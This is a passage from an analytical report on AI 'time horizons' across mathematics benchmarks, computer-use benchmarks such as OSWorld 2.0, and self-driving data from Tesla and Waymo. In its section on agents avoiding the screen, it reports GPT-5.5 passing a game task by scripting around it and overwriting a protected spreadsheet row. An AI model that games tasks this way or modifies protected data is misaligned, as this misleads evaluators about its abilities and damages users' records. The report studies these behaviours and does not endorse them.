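The choice of human reference may also explain much of the gap between the two studies. METR's mathematics horizons for 2025 started at around 50 minutes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March of that year, had a Project Euler horizon about a tenth as long. METR's figures compare models with a contestant who usually fails the hardest question, and the Project Euler figure compares them with the five fastest people on the website.

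A comparison with software is just as uncertain. GPT-5's horizon was 3 hours 34 minutes on METR's suite and 34 minutes on Project Euler, a ratio of about six. For Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, the ratio was about three and a half. The drop is consistent with horizons growing faster in mathematics than in software, but the interval for Opus 4.6 on METR's suite is so wide that its ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 20.

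Project Euler problems also mix mathematics with programming, which AI systems do quickly. Holmes and Schmitt give the example of a problem that takes a person half an hour of thinking and two hours of coding. A model might need 45 minutes to think and 15 to code, so it would finish in less than half the time despite being slower at the mathematics. A time horizon measured on these problems partly reflects software ability, so it may be a poor guide to how well a system writes proofs.

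The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested that as problems get harder, the effort AI systems need grows faster than the effort people need. Holmes and Schmitt measured a model's effort by how much text it generates for each correct answer, including its reasoning. For 20 of 25 configurations, effort grew more slowly than human time. GPT-5.4, for example, needed only about 4.4 times as much text for a problem that takes people ten times as long. This result covers only problems that a model solved at least half the time. On longer problems, the models struggle mainly because they fail more often, which is what a horizon measures.

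A model's time horizon also depends on the program around it. GPT-5's horizon rose from 34 minutes to 1 hour 26 minutes inside an agent scaffold, and Grok 4 Fast's rose from 19 minutes to 1 hour 44 minutes. The comparison was not controlled, partly because the agents could submit several answers and learn which were wrong.

### Horizons without written-out reasoning

Most of these models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Think Fast*, a June 2026 study, measured horizons without that written reasoning and found doubling times from 246 to 387 days, depending on the category of task. Over two years, the fastest rate would multiply a horizon by about eight and the slowest by less than four. If those differences are real, a fixed conversion between the fastest and slowest categories would be wrong by a factor of about two by then.

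The study includes a warning about noise, so the range is weak evidence that the categories grow at different rates. Even in the fastest category, time horizons double more slowly than in METR's software trend (about every 131 days) or on Project Euler (every 75 days). This may be because much of the recent growth comes from models reasoning at greater length, but the studies also use different tasks, which could explain some of the difference.

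### Saturated benchmarks

Like METR's software suite, mathematics benchmarks have been running out of tasks that models fail. When Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) introduced FrontierMath, a set of original problems by expert mathematicians, leading models had near-perfect scores on MATH but solved less than 2% of the new problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, reports in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of the main set and 38% of Tier 4, the hardest part. In June 2026 it corrected errors in 42% of the problems, so later scores are not directly comparable with these. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims 98% on Tier 4.

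According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take several days. Even with these times, a near-perfect score cannot be used to estimate a model's horizon precisely, because a single problem can change the estimate by months. Suppose that all 43 problems in the corrected Tier 4 took 20 hours and the slope was 0.6. A model that solved 42 of them would have a horizon of about 1,500 hours, or nine months of work, while a model that solved 41 would have a horizon of about 650 hours, or four months.

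### When nobody knows the human time

Many open problems are too hard for current models. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 conjectures associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Each system gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

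Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, at costs of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, Astra solved three more, and the total cost exceeded $220,000. It solved two of the five problems on every attempt (six of six and four of four) and the other three only sometimes. Another 172 attempts on the remaining problems failed.

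These scores probably understate the models' mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be much more work than finding it. An OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture with an 18-page proof, but a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to build up a known result that the 18-page proof could cite. The scores also went out of date quickly. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs.

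None of this gives a horizon, because there was no successful human attempt to time. A problem's age is no substitute for working time, since some Erdős problems attracted little attention for decades. Assuming a length doesn't help either, because the horizon is proportional to whatever length is assumed. With a slope of 0.6, solving 2 of 68 problems implies a horizon of about 1/57 of their length. Astra's horizon would be 35 hours if each problem would take a person a year of work, and 350 hours if each would take ten years.

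The number of problems solved within a fixed budget is still informative, as long as nobody converts it into hours. Another option is an ability score like those test designers use, estimated from which questions each test-taker gets right, without reference to time. Nguyen and Fithian calculated such scores for METR's software data and found that, after rescaling, they matched METR's horizons almost exactly. They suggest plotting ability scores when there is doubt about what a horizon means. However, the scores have no natural unit, so they don't translate into workdays or workweeks.

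Research problems that people have already solved can still be measured in human time. In a project called First Proof, eleven mathematicians gave AI models ten problems that they had proved but not yet published. The models had a week, less time than Lauren Williams of Harvard and a co-author had needed for theirs, Scientific American reported. In the first round, the models together solved "maybe eight" and also produced thousands of pages of garbage, according to a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. The mathematicians could report how long their proofs took, which would give each problem a human time. But ten problems are too few to fit a reliable curve, and a combined total does not give any one model's success rate.

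Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI that human solving time is not a great way to think about difficulty. A top student has about an hour and a half for an olympiad problem, but many professional mathematicians would take longer because they are less motivated and a contest calls for a narrow set of techniques. In the same interview, he said the biggest obstacle to automated research was that models could not do tasks that take a person six months. Both views can hold if time is a poor guide to the difficulty of a contest problem but a better guide to how long someone must keep a line of research going.

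Litt also thought the models were much weaker in algebraic geometry and number theory than at proving inequalities, where they can test ideas by writing code. A single horizon for mathematics would hide that difference. In the interview, which The Algorithmic Bridge dates to January 2026, he put AI systems at about the level of a contest problem. The Algorithmic Bridge says this view was obsolete by May, when the unit distance result appeared. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances by Astra on 1 August, including solutions to three Erdős problems.

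## Operating a computer through its screen

In computer use, a model works on a desktop as a person does, by looking at the screen, moving the mouse and typing, whereas programming and mathematics tasks reach it as text. The scaffold sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action, such as a click 300 pixels across and 540 down. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or runs out of steps.

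METR's 2025 comparison of domains found that horizons for computer use were far shorter than those for software but were growing at a similar rate. If that still holds, one autonomy level could cover both domains.

### OSWorld and WebArena

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents 369 tasks on a real Linux desktop. An agent might have to take the subtitles out of a video and save them as a file, or delete Amazon's cookies from the browser. About a quarter of the tasks involve several applications. A script checks the state of the machine at the end, so the agent can take any route that works. Thirty tasks are impossible because they ask for features that the software lacks, and the correct response is to say so.

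The human times come from computer science students who had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or the applications. Their median time was 112 seconds, and they completed 72.36% of the tasks. The best AI system in the paper completed 12.24%.

WebArena has 812 tasks, all on websites that HackerNoon's *Can Your AI Actually Use a Computer?* describes as realistic mock versions of shops, forums and code repositories. When Xie and colleagues gave people 100 of these tasks, the median time was 35 seconds and 88% of attempts succeeded. In the WebArena results that METR used, models read each page's code, which lists its buttons and links as text.

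### Converting a score into a horizon

METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it used its shortcut with a slope β of 0.6. If every task took people the same time *t*, a model with score *s* would have a 50% horizon of

$$h = t \cdot 2^{\,\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}}$$

METR divided the human times by the success rate of 0.7236 to allow for failed attempts, which raises the median from 112 seconds to about 155. A model that scores 40% has odds of success of 0.67, and the natural logarithm of 0.67 is −0.41. Dividing that by 0.6 gives −0.68 doublings, and 2 to the power −0.68 is 0.63. The model's horizon is therefore about 97 seconds, about one-sixtieth of the 100 minutes METR had estimated for software.

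METR puts the gap at 40 to 100 times in its summary, about 50 times in its results and about 100 times in its conclusion. The figures may differ partly because METR compared computer use with a group of domains whose horizons ranged from about 50 to 200 minutes. The bottom of that range is 31 times as long as a 97-second horizon, and the top is 124 times as long.

Treating all tasks as equally long is a simplification, but it changes the result little at a score of 40%. About 29% of OSWorld tasks took the students under a minute, and about 30% took more than three minutes. Those shares fit a spread of about 1.5 doublings around the median. Including this spread lowers the horizon from 97 seconds to about 90.

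The assumed slope matters much more, especially at high scores:

| Score on OSWorld | Horizon if β is 0.3 | Horizon if β is 0.6 | Horizon if β is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.24% | 2 s | 16 s | 39 s |
| 40% | 61 s | 97 s | 117 s |
| 80% | 63 min | 13 min | 7 min |

For a score of 80%, the formula with METR's slope gives a time horizon of about 13 minutes. Most of the tasks are far shorter than that, so the figure is an extrapolation, and a different slope could give anything from 7 minutes to an hour.

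In the 2024 results, GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, solved 16.8% of the tasks that took people under a minute, 13.1% of those that took one to three minutes and 4.6% of the longer ones. If the short tasks typically took half a minute and the long ones six minutes, the slope was about 0.4. The true slope is probably steeper, because agents sometimes passed the impossible tasks by giving up.

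### Why horizons were so short

METR suggested that poor tools might explain part of the gap. Xie and colleagues had examined 550 failed runs and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75%. The models often planned the right steps and then clicked in the wrong place. A missed click could open a pop-up or an unrelated program, and the agent often could not return to the task.

However, a run can contain a bad click and still fail for another reason. The OSWorld experiments partly tested this, because some versions removed the need to aim. GPT-4V solved 5.26% of tasks from screenshots alone and 11.77% when the researchers drew numbered boxes around the items on the screen, so that it only had to name a number. Better aim may have doubled its success rate, but about seven in eight tasks still failed.

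Mouse errors are a weaker explanation for the short horizons on WebArena. Models that read a page's code don't have to find buttons by eye, yet their horizons were also about 50 times shorter than in software. METR raised this objection to its own hypothesis.

Agents also failed because they were unfamiliar with the software. When asked to reduce the brightness of a picture in GIMP, an image editor, the agent tried menus at random until it ran out of steps. On 28 tasks that agents usually handled fairly well, moving or shrinking the windows, or cluttering the screen with other programs, cut their success rate by more than 60%.

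People's speed at using computers probably accounts for some of the gap. After years of practice with menus and windows, they can put a heading in bold or close a pop-up within seconds. A model that can't do this reliably gets a horizon of seconds, even if it does well on tasks that take people longer. In the 2024 tests, agents did better than people at tasks such as monitoring the processor for 30 seconds and reporting the results, which a short command can do. If this explanation is right, short horizons on both OSWorld and WebArena partly reflect how good people are at using computers.

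### OSWorld 2.0

By mid-2026, models had little room left to improve on the original OSWorld. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists scores of 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, 78.7% for GPT-5.5 and 78.4% for both Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All four scored above the students' 72%.

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong et al., June 2026) replaced the short tasks with 108 long ones, such as filing an expense claim for a conference trip. For that task, the agent has to read the reimbursement rules, find receipts in an email inbox, match them to bank charges and look up the employee's number in an earlier claim. Some tasks change while the agent is working, because a new message alters the budget or the deadline.

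The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as in the first OSWorld. The 1.6-hour figure is a rough estimate because two annotators each gave a range for every task, such as two to five hours, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the two midpoints.

OSWorld 2.0 reports two scores for its tasks, which have about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent meets, while the binary score counts a task only if the agent meets all of them. In one run of the expense claim, an agent took 493 steps, submitted the report and earned a partial score of 0.76. Its binary score was zero because it got some details of the daily allowance wrong and left out a few images.

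Only the binary score can be turned into a horizon, because the logistic model describes the chance of completing a task. The table shows the horizons of three models on both benchmarks, calculated with a slope of 0.6 and assuming that all tasks within a benchmark are equally long.

| Model | OSWorld score | Implied horizon | OSWorld 2.0 binary score | Implied horizon | OSWorld 2.0 partial score |
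|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | 17 min | 20.6% | 20 min | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 12 min | 13.0% | 11 min | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 11 min | 8.3% | 6 min | 41.5% |

Using the partial score by mistake would give Opus 4.8 a horizon of two hours, six times too long.

The two benchmarks agree surprisingly well. Each horizon is an extrapolation, but one extrapolates upwards from tasks of a few minutes and the other downwards from tasks of over an hour. Together they also give an estimate of the slope, which METR had noted would be possible with two benchmarks in one domain:

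$$\beta = \frac{\ln\frac{s_1}{1-s_1} - \ln\frac{s_2}{1-s_2}}{\log_2(t_2/t_1)}$$

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are a model's scores on OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the benchmarks' typical task lengths, which are 5.2 doublings apart. The slope is 0.57 for Opus 4.8, 0.61 for GPT-5.5 and 0.71 for Sonnet 4.6, so METR's assumed value of 0.6 looks reasonable for computer use.

METR also warned that two benchmarks may differ in more than task length, and these do. A task with 27 checkpoints gives an agent many chances to fail on a detail. Some failures may also be scoring errors. Yuan and colleagues marked about 40% of the GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 runs they analyzed as plausibly affected by a mismatch between what the agent did and what the scoring program recorded. If many of those runs deserved to pass, the horizons from OSWorld 2.0 are too short.

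### Does length predict difficulty here?

Yuan and colleagues doubt that the pattern Kwa and colleagues found in software carries over fully to computer use. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. They conclude that difficulty depends on what a task demands as well as on how long it takes.

A short horizon would produce much the same result, though, because an agent with an 11-minute horizon should fail most 25-minute tasks, however well length predicts difficulty. A better test is whether success falls with length at the expected rate. The table compares GPT-5.5's results with the number of successes that an 11-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6 predict, using a typical task length for each group.

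| Human time | Tasks | Predicted successes | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 min | 25 | 8 | 6 |
| 45 to 90 min | 21 | 4 | 4 |
| 90 to 137 min | 24 | 3 | 4 |
| 137 to 163 min | 21 | 2 | 1 |
| 163 min or more | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The model fits about as well as one could expect with so few successes. The data are too sparse to confirm a slope of 0.6, but they don't show that task length has stopped mattering.

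A clear exception is a booking task in which a pop-up keeps moving around the screen. A person can close it easily, but an agent that works from screenshots clicks where it was a moment ago. Yuan and colleagues consider some tasks of this kind structurally impossible for such agents. Only six of the 108 tasks have a screen that changes in this way, so they barely affect the overall score. A benchmark with more of them would give a shorter horizon.

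The main causes of failure had also changed since 2024. Agents could now click and type well enough, but they lost track of instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. More accurate clicking would do little to solve these problems, which resemble the difficulty METR had seen agents have with stringing many actions together in software tasks.

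### Agents that avoid the screen

Many agents now do part of the work without using the screen as a person would. In a breakdown of how models approached OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these and the visible interface. GPT-5.5 passed a task based on Chrome's dinosaur game by inserting a script that read the picture and pressed the keys, so its success does not show whether it could play the game itself.

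This makes computer use harder to treat as a separate domain. When an agent edits a spreadsheet by rewriting the underlying file, its score depends on its programming ability and will rise as that ability improves. The shortcut can also cause errors, as when GPT-5.5 edited the file directly in a purchasing task and overwrote a protected row.

Scores also depend on the scaffold. *Agent Alpha* (2026) compared two scaffolds on OSWorld with the same model, GPT-5 mini. One scored 54.29% and the other 64.27%, which at a slope of 0.6 corresponds to horizons of about three and five minutes. The higher-scoring scaffold explored several courses of action and took about 19 minutes per task on average, although the median task takes a person under two minutes. A computer-use agent can therefore be much slower than a person, unlike the agents in METR's software tests.

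On OSWorld 2.0, letting Claude Opus 4.7 take several actions per turn raised its binary score from 13.9% to 18.2%. The implied horizon rose from 12 to 17 minutes.

### Whether the gap has closed since 2025

The best estimate is that the gap between computer use and software still held in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8's horizon of 17 to 20 minutes for computer use is about 40 times shorter than the 12 hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in software. That ratio is at the lower end of METR's range for 2025, but the interval around the software figure is wide, so it could be anywhere from 15 to over 200. Opus 4.8 is the newer model, so its software horizon is probably longer than 12 hours, which would make the gap wider.

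The growth rates are also similar. Human times cancel out when comparing two scores on the same benchmark, so the number of doublings depends only on the scores and the slope. At a slope of 0.6, the rise from 12.24% in April 2024 to 83.4% by June 2026 is about six doublings, or one every 4.4 months. METR's doubling time for software models since 2023 is almost identical, at 131 days (4.3 months). But the estimated doubling time is proportional to the assumed slope, so it would be half as long at a slope of 0.3 and about seven months at a slope of 1. The 2024 score also came from a model that read a text description of the screen, and the benchmark's tasks have since been revised.

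Results from later in the year are harder to interpret. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reports 73% for Sai, an agent made by Simular, and 62.57% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Cross calls the 73% a success rate and infers that agents could handle about three-quarters of such tasks without human help, which follows only if each task was scored pass or fail. If so, the scores would imply horizons of about five hours for Sai and three for Sol, and the gap with software would have shrunk sharply within two months.

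They are more likely to be partial scores. GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% in June, so 62.57% would be an ordinary improvement for its successor, whereas a rise to that level from 13% on the binary score would be almost fivefold. Agents also need to have the same tools to be comparable. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system for OSWorld 2.0 that uses shell commands as well as mouse and keyboard actions, and notes that the main official baselines typically use only mouse and keyboard actions.

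Newer models may have changed these results again. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it compared the model with its rivals on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. That test is less informative about computer use, because graphical software is listed as the main tool for only 34% of its public tasks. OS-Omni, a benchmark published on 27 November, covers desktop computers, phones and the web. Ellis reports in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* that agents still fell well short of people on its long tasks.

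## Driving

Driving has no separate tasks to count as successes or failures, because a drive lasts as long as the driver likes, whereas a software task ends with a result that a program can check. To include driving in its 2025 comparison of domains, METR counted an hour without a human takeover as success at an hour-long task. Driving was the only domain in that comparison with evidence from real use, as the others used benchmarks.

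### From miles to a horizon

METR's data cover Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the owner watches the road and takes over when something goes wrong. Engineers call such a takeover a disengagement. METR took the average distance between disengagements from the Tesla FSD Tracker, a website with data from volunteers. Fortune (2025) describes testers logging problems on the car's screen during a trip, with weekly recognition for the top contributors. The FSD Community Tracker defines a disengagement as critical if the driver acted for safety, such as to avoid an accident or stop the car from running a red light, and as non-critical if, for example, the driver took over because the car was in the wrong lane.

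METR dropped software versions with few city or highway miles and adjusted the rest so that both kinds of road counted equally. It then converted distance into time, assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways, which averages 40 mph over equal distances. In July 2025, according to Fortune, the tracker showed a critical disengagement about every 340 miles for FSD version 13.2.9. By METR's conversion, that is a mean time between failures of about 8.5 hours.

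The 50% horizon is shorter than the mean because a few very long runs pull the mean up. METR assumed that the system fails at a constant rate, like a radioactive atom that is equally likely to decay in any minute. If *M* is the mean time between failures, the chance of driving for time *t* without one, and the horizon at success rate *q*, are

$$S(t) = e^{-t/M}, \qquad h_q = M \ln\frac{1}{q}$$

At *q* = 0.5 the logarithm is ln 2, about 0.69, so the 340-mile figure gives a 50% horizon of 5.9 hours. The horizon would be shorter if non-critical disengagements also counted as failures. The formula needs no slope β, and METR regards the mean time between failures as a valid measure in its own right. Human time and the system's running time are the same in driving, because a car has to move at the speed of traffic.

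Real failure rates vary. Roth analyzed the tracker's data from June 2026 in a personal blog post, *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, and found no critical disengagements in Nevada or Florida, while California and Oregon lagged behind the other states. When the rate varies from drive to drive, METR's formula gives too short a horizon. In an extreme case, a system might never fail on half of all drives and fail at twice the average rate on the other half. At least half of the drives would then succeed at any length, so the 50% horizon would be infinite, although the mean time between failures would be the same as with a constant rate.

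### Whether growth is still slow

METR found that Tesla's horizon had doubled about every 20 months, compared with about every four months for software. It noted that drivers may use FSD mainly where they know it works, which would make the measured horizon too long. METR was more concerned that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was probably far ahead of Tesla but did not publish the data needed to calculate a horizon. Waymo had claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR did not know how to interpret that claim.

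Roth's figures extend the Tesla series by a year. The horizons in this table use METR's conversion and assume equal city and highway miles.

| FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 | 2.2 h |
| 11.4.4 | 208 | 3.6 h |
| 12.6.4 | 209 | 3.6 h |
| 13.2.9 | 395 | 6.8 h |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 | 18 h |
| All of version 14, June 2026 | 1,950 | 34 h |

From version 10 to version 13, the horizon doubled 1.6 times in roughly three years, which is close to METR's rate. Version 14 then added between 1.4 and 2.3 doublings in about a year. Over all four years or so, the horizon doubled every 12 to 16 months, depending on which of the last two rows one uses. Roth estimates a doubling time of 0.97 years, giving recent versions more weight.

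The lower row for version 14 is probably too generous. It includes version 14.1, which went only to a small group of early testers and at one point showed 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement. Roth attributes the later fall in that figure to the small sample rather than to worse software. Among 17 testers with usable data on both versions 13 and 14, the share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by 1.6 percentage points on average. The measure also has few failures left to count, like a saturated benchmark, since 76% of the tester records for version 14 contain no critical disengagement.

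Some of the growth may come from drivers instead of software. Tesla now counts "streaks" of miles driven without a takeover, and InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* describes owners who tolerate minor infractions to keep a streak going. Others have found ways to regain control without ending it, such as pressing the park button while moving. Both practices make the system look more reliable without changing how it drives.

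Crash data show much less progress. In November 2025, Tesla reported one major collision per 5.1 million miles with FSD engaged in North America, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). By October 2026, the distance had risen to 6.0 million miles, according to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*. At that rate, it would double in about four years. Tesla always counts a crash against FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact.

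The critical newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) argues that safety has declined. Federal filings show 950 airbag crashes with Tesla's driver assistance in January to September 2026, about 170% more than a year earlier. Tesla's reported FSD mileage grew by about 160% between its two reports, so the filings are consistent with no improvement in crashes per mile. Harder driving could be part of the reason, because Motorhead also notes that the share of miles off the highway rose from 36% to 42%.

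Supervised crash rates are a poor measure of the software because the driver prevents many crashes. Roth estimates that version 14 has about 2,700 critical disengagements for every major crash. Nobody knows how many of those disengagements would have ended in a crash if the driver had done nothing.

Driving horizons are still growing more slowly than software horizons, though METR's 20-month doubling time for driving now looks too long for the tracker data. A horizon that doubles every year grows fourfold in two years, while one that doubles every 131 days, METR's figure for software since 2023, grows 48-fold. If the jump to version 14 marked a lasting change of pace, driving horizons would be doubling every six to nine months, but one release is too little evidence to conclude that.

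### Why a 50% horizon misleads

An autonomy scale based on 50% horizons would put both FSD version 14 and Claude Opus 4.6, which has a software horizon of about 12 hours, at the workday level. Yet the car still needs someone to watch it constantly. When a coding task fails, the user usually only has to check the work and try again, but a driving failure can kill someone before anyone catches the mistake.

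The required success rate therefore matters far more in driving. For a system that fails once in 100 hours on average, the horizons are:

| Required chance of no failure | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 69 hours |
| 80% | 22 hours |
| 99% | 1 hour |
| 99.9% | 6 minutes |
| 99.99% | 36 seconds |

All five figures describe the same system. Going by the 50% figure, it could drive for nearly three days, but going by the 99.9% figure, it shouldn't drive alone even to the nearest supermarket. At high success rates, the horizon is almost exactly the mean time between failures multiplied by the accepted risk of failure, so a system needs a mean of about 1,000 hours between failures to drive for one hour at 99.9%.

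Version 14's 1,950 miles correspond to a mean of 49 hours between safety takeovers. The driver would have to take over for safety on about one in every 150 trips of 20 minutes. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid trips a week. At Version 14's rate, that many trips would require more than 3,000 safety takeovers a week.

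Waymo's record gives a rough idea of how reliable a company wants its system to be before it removes the driver. Roth puts the threshold at about 30,000 city miles between disengagements. At METR's city speed, that distance takes 1,000 hours, which gives a 99.9% horizon of one hour. The 99.9% horizon for FSD version 14 is about three minutes. Allowing for the mix of roads in the tracker, Roth calculates that Tesla needs a 25-fold improvement and projects that it will reach the threshold around 2031. At METR's slower rate of one doubling every 20 months, Tesla would reach it in 2034.

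### What counts as a failure at Waymo

California publishes some of the data that METR wanted. Between December 2024 and November 2025, Waymo's test vehicles drove 3,346,709 miles in the state with 174 disengagements, or one every 19,234 miles, according to Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. At 30 mph, that is a mean of 641 hours between disengagements and a 50% horizon of about 440 hours, 13 times as long as Tesla's best figure in the table.

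The trend in these reports looks very slow. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) records that Waymo's distance per disengagement rose from 5,600 miles to 11,000 in one year. It then took seven more years to reach 19,234 miles, which is 0.8 doublings, or a rate of one doubling in nearly nine years.

The reports are a weak basis for that conclusion, because they cover test driving only. California's motor vehicle agency, the DMV, says in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that companies need not report disengagements for vehicles already in commercial service. As Waymo moves reliable driving out of testing, the remaining test miles may be the harder ones. The agency also says the figures are not designed for comparing companies. Zoox, for example, averaged 60,682 miles per disengagement, three times Waymo's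 figure, but that average rests on just 20 disengagements. California plans to replace the statistic with others, including hard braking, traffic violations and vehicles that get stuck.

Once a car has no driver, nobody is there to disengage the system, so researchers count crashes. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. About three of its crashes caused a serious or fatal injury, where human drivers would have had about 58. These rates give horizons too:

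| Event counted as failure | Waymo, 50% horizon | Human drivers, 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Test driver takes over | 440 hours | not applicable |
| Crash with any injury | 34,000 hours | 6,100 hours |
| Crash with a serious or fatal injury | about 2 million hours | about 110,000 hours |

Waymo's figure of two million hours, or a thousand workyears, measures how rarely people get hurt, while a coding agent's 12-hour horizon measures how hard a problem the agent can solve. The larger figure therefore doesn't show that Waymo's software is more capable. The second hour of driving is usually no harder than the first, but a long programming task is more than a series of short ones.

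The table also shows that people fail by this measure, whereas the length of a software task is based only on successful attempts. Human drivers therefore have their own horizon, and Waymo's appears to be longer. The figures are the company's own, but researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, also found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers', although ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* notes that the sample there was small.

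Crash horizons have not grown much either. Waymo reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes in June 2026, the same as in an earlier update, when it was driving over four million miles a week. The figure is a cumulative average, so it moves slowly, and other drivers limit how much it can improve. About half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, which the car behind often causes.

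Tesla has driven too few driverless miles to establish whether it is safer than Waymo. It removed the safety monitors from some of its robotaxis on 22 January 2026 and reported 3.1 million driverless miles by 18 October, with no injuries, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*. Even a perfect record over that distance is consistent with a true rate of up to about one injury crash per million miles. Motorhead disputes Tesla's no-injury record, counting 24 driverless crashes in the federal data through September, one of which put someone in hospital.

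Motorhead also found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi, three of them since January. In four, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself before the operator took control. Each such takeover would count as a disengagement by METR's method. Nobody can calculate Tesla's driverless horizon from crash reports, because they cover only takeovers that ended in a crash.

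### Different systems in different domains

Tesla and Waymo built their systems to drive, and neither system can write a program or prove a theorem. The language models in METR's software chart do not drive these cars. Researchers have tested many of the same models in software, mathematics and computer use, so it makes sense to compare GPT-5's horizons across these domains. The comparison cannot include driving, because GPT-5 has no measured driving horizon.

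METR's comparison therefore describes the field of AI as a whole. It shows that time horizons grew more slowly in the best available driving data than they did for the best coding models. This gap may reflect the companies involved and the safety demands on them as well as the difficulty of driving. The comparison doesn't show that any one system has long software horizons and slowly growing driving horizons. Testing that would require evaluating general-purpose models on physical tasks.

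METR's study included one robotics benchmark, RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. METR had no human times for the 18 tasks, so it used the length of the demonstrations that come with the benchmark. It took the scores from a public leaderboard, and wanted results for each task to test whether longer tasks were harder. Its written conclusions do not mention robotics. The RLBench results can't show whether one autonomy level describes a single system across domains, because the leaderboard ranks systems built for robot control.

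Evidence about general-purpose models is much newer. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) collects results for language models that control robots, mostly from preprints less than two months old. On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, GPT-6 Astra solved 22.48% of tasks by sending movement commands directly, more than any of the 40 public robot-control systems at the time. A previous-generation model solved 0.88% under the same conditions. Progress was far faster than in Tesla's data, though Astra's score on RoboDojo varies with the tools, guidance and number of steps allowed, and other teams report results of up to 85%.

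The ability is uneven across broader tests. Astra solved 19% of tasks on a benchmark called RobotWorld but none of its 11 locomotion tasks. These scores can't be converted into time horizons without human completion times. Results on a benchmark called LADDER suggest that task length matters in robotics, since trained robot-control systems succeed less often as tasks get longer. Astra recovers part of that loss.

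Drivers must react in real time, but most of these tests remove that demand. The models take seconds to tens of seconds for each decision, and many simulations pause while they think. At 30 mph, a car travels 67 metres in five seconds. RT-Safe, a benchmark in which models must follow routes without colliding, tested eight models on the same difficult routes with and without the pause. Without it, the share of routes they completed safely fell from 19.8% to 0.7%, and collisions rose 12-fold.

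Length in human time does not capture this difference, because the routes were the same length in both tests. Grid Robotics recommends using human time for robot tasks too, but reporting the robot's own time separately. In one evaluation, a real robot took about 100 times as long as a person would to do the tasks.

Even within robotics, one rating hides large differences between models. The Robot Intelligence Index combines 22 benchmarks into one score per model. Of the 23 models that rank in the top three on at least one benchmark, 13 rank in the bottom half on another.

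## Video understanding, where the horizon measure fails

METR's 2025 comparison of domains included questions about videos, but METR left them off its chart of time horizons because a video's length made little difference to how hard the questions were.

### The 1,000-minute horizon

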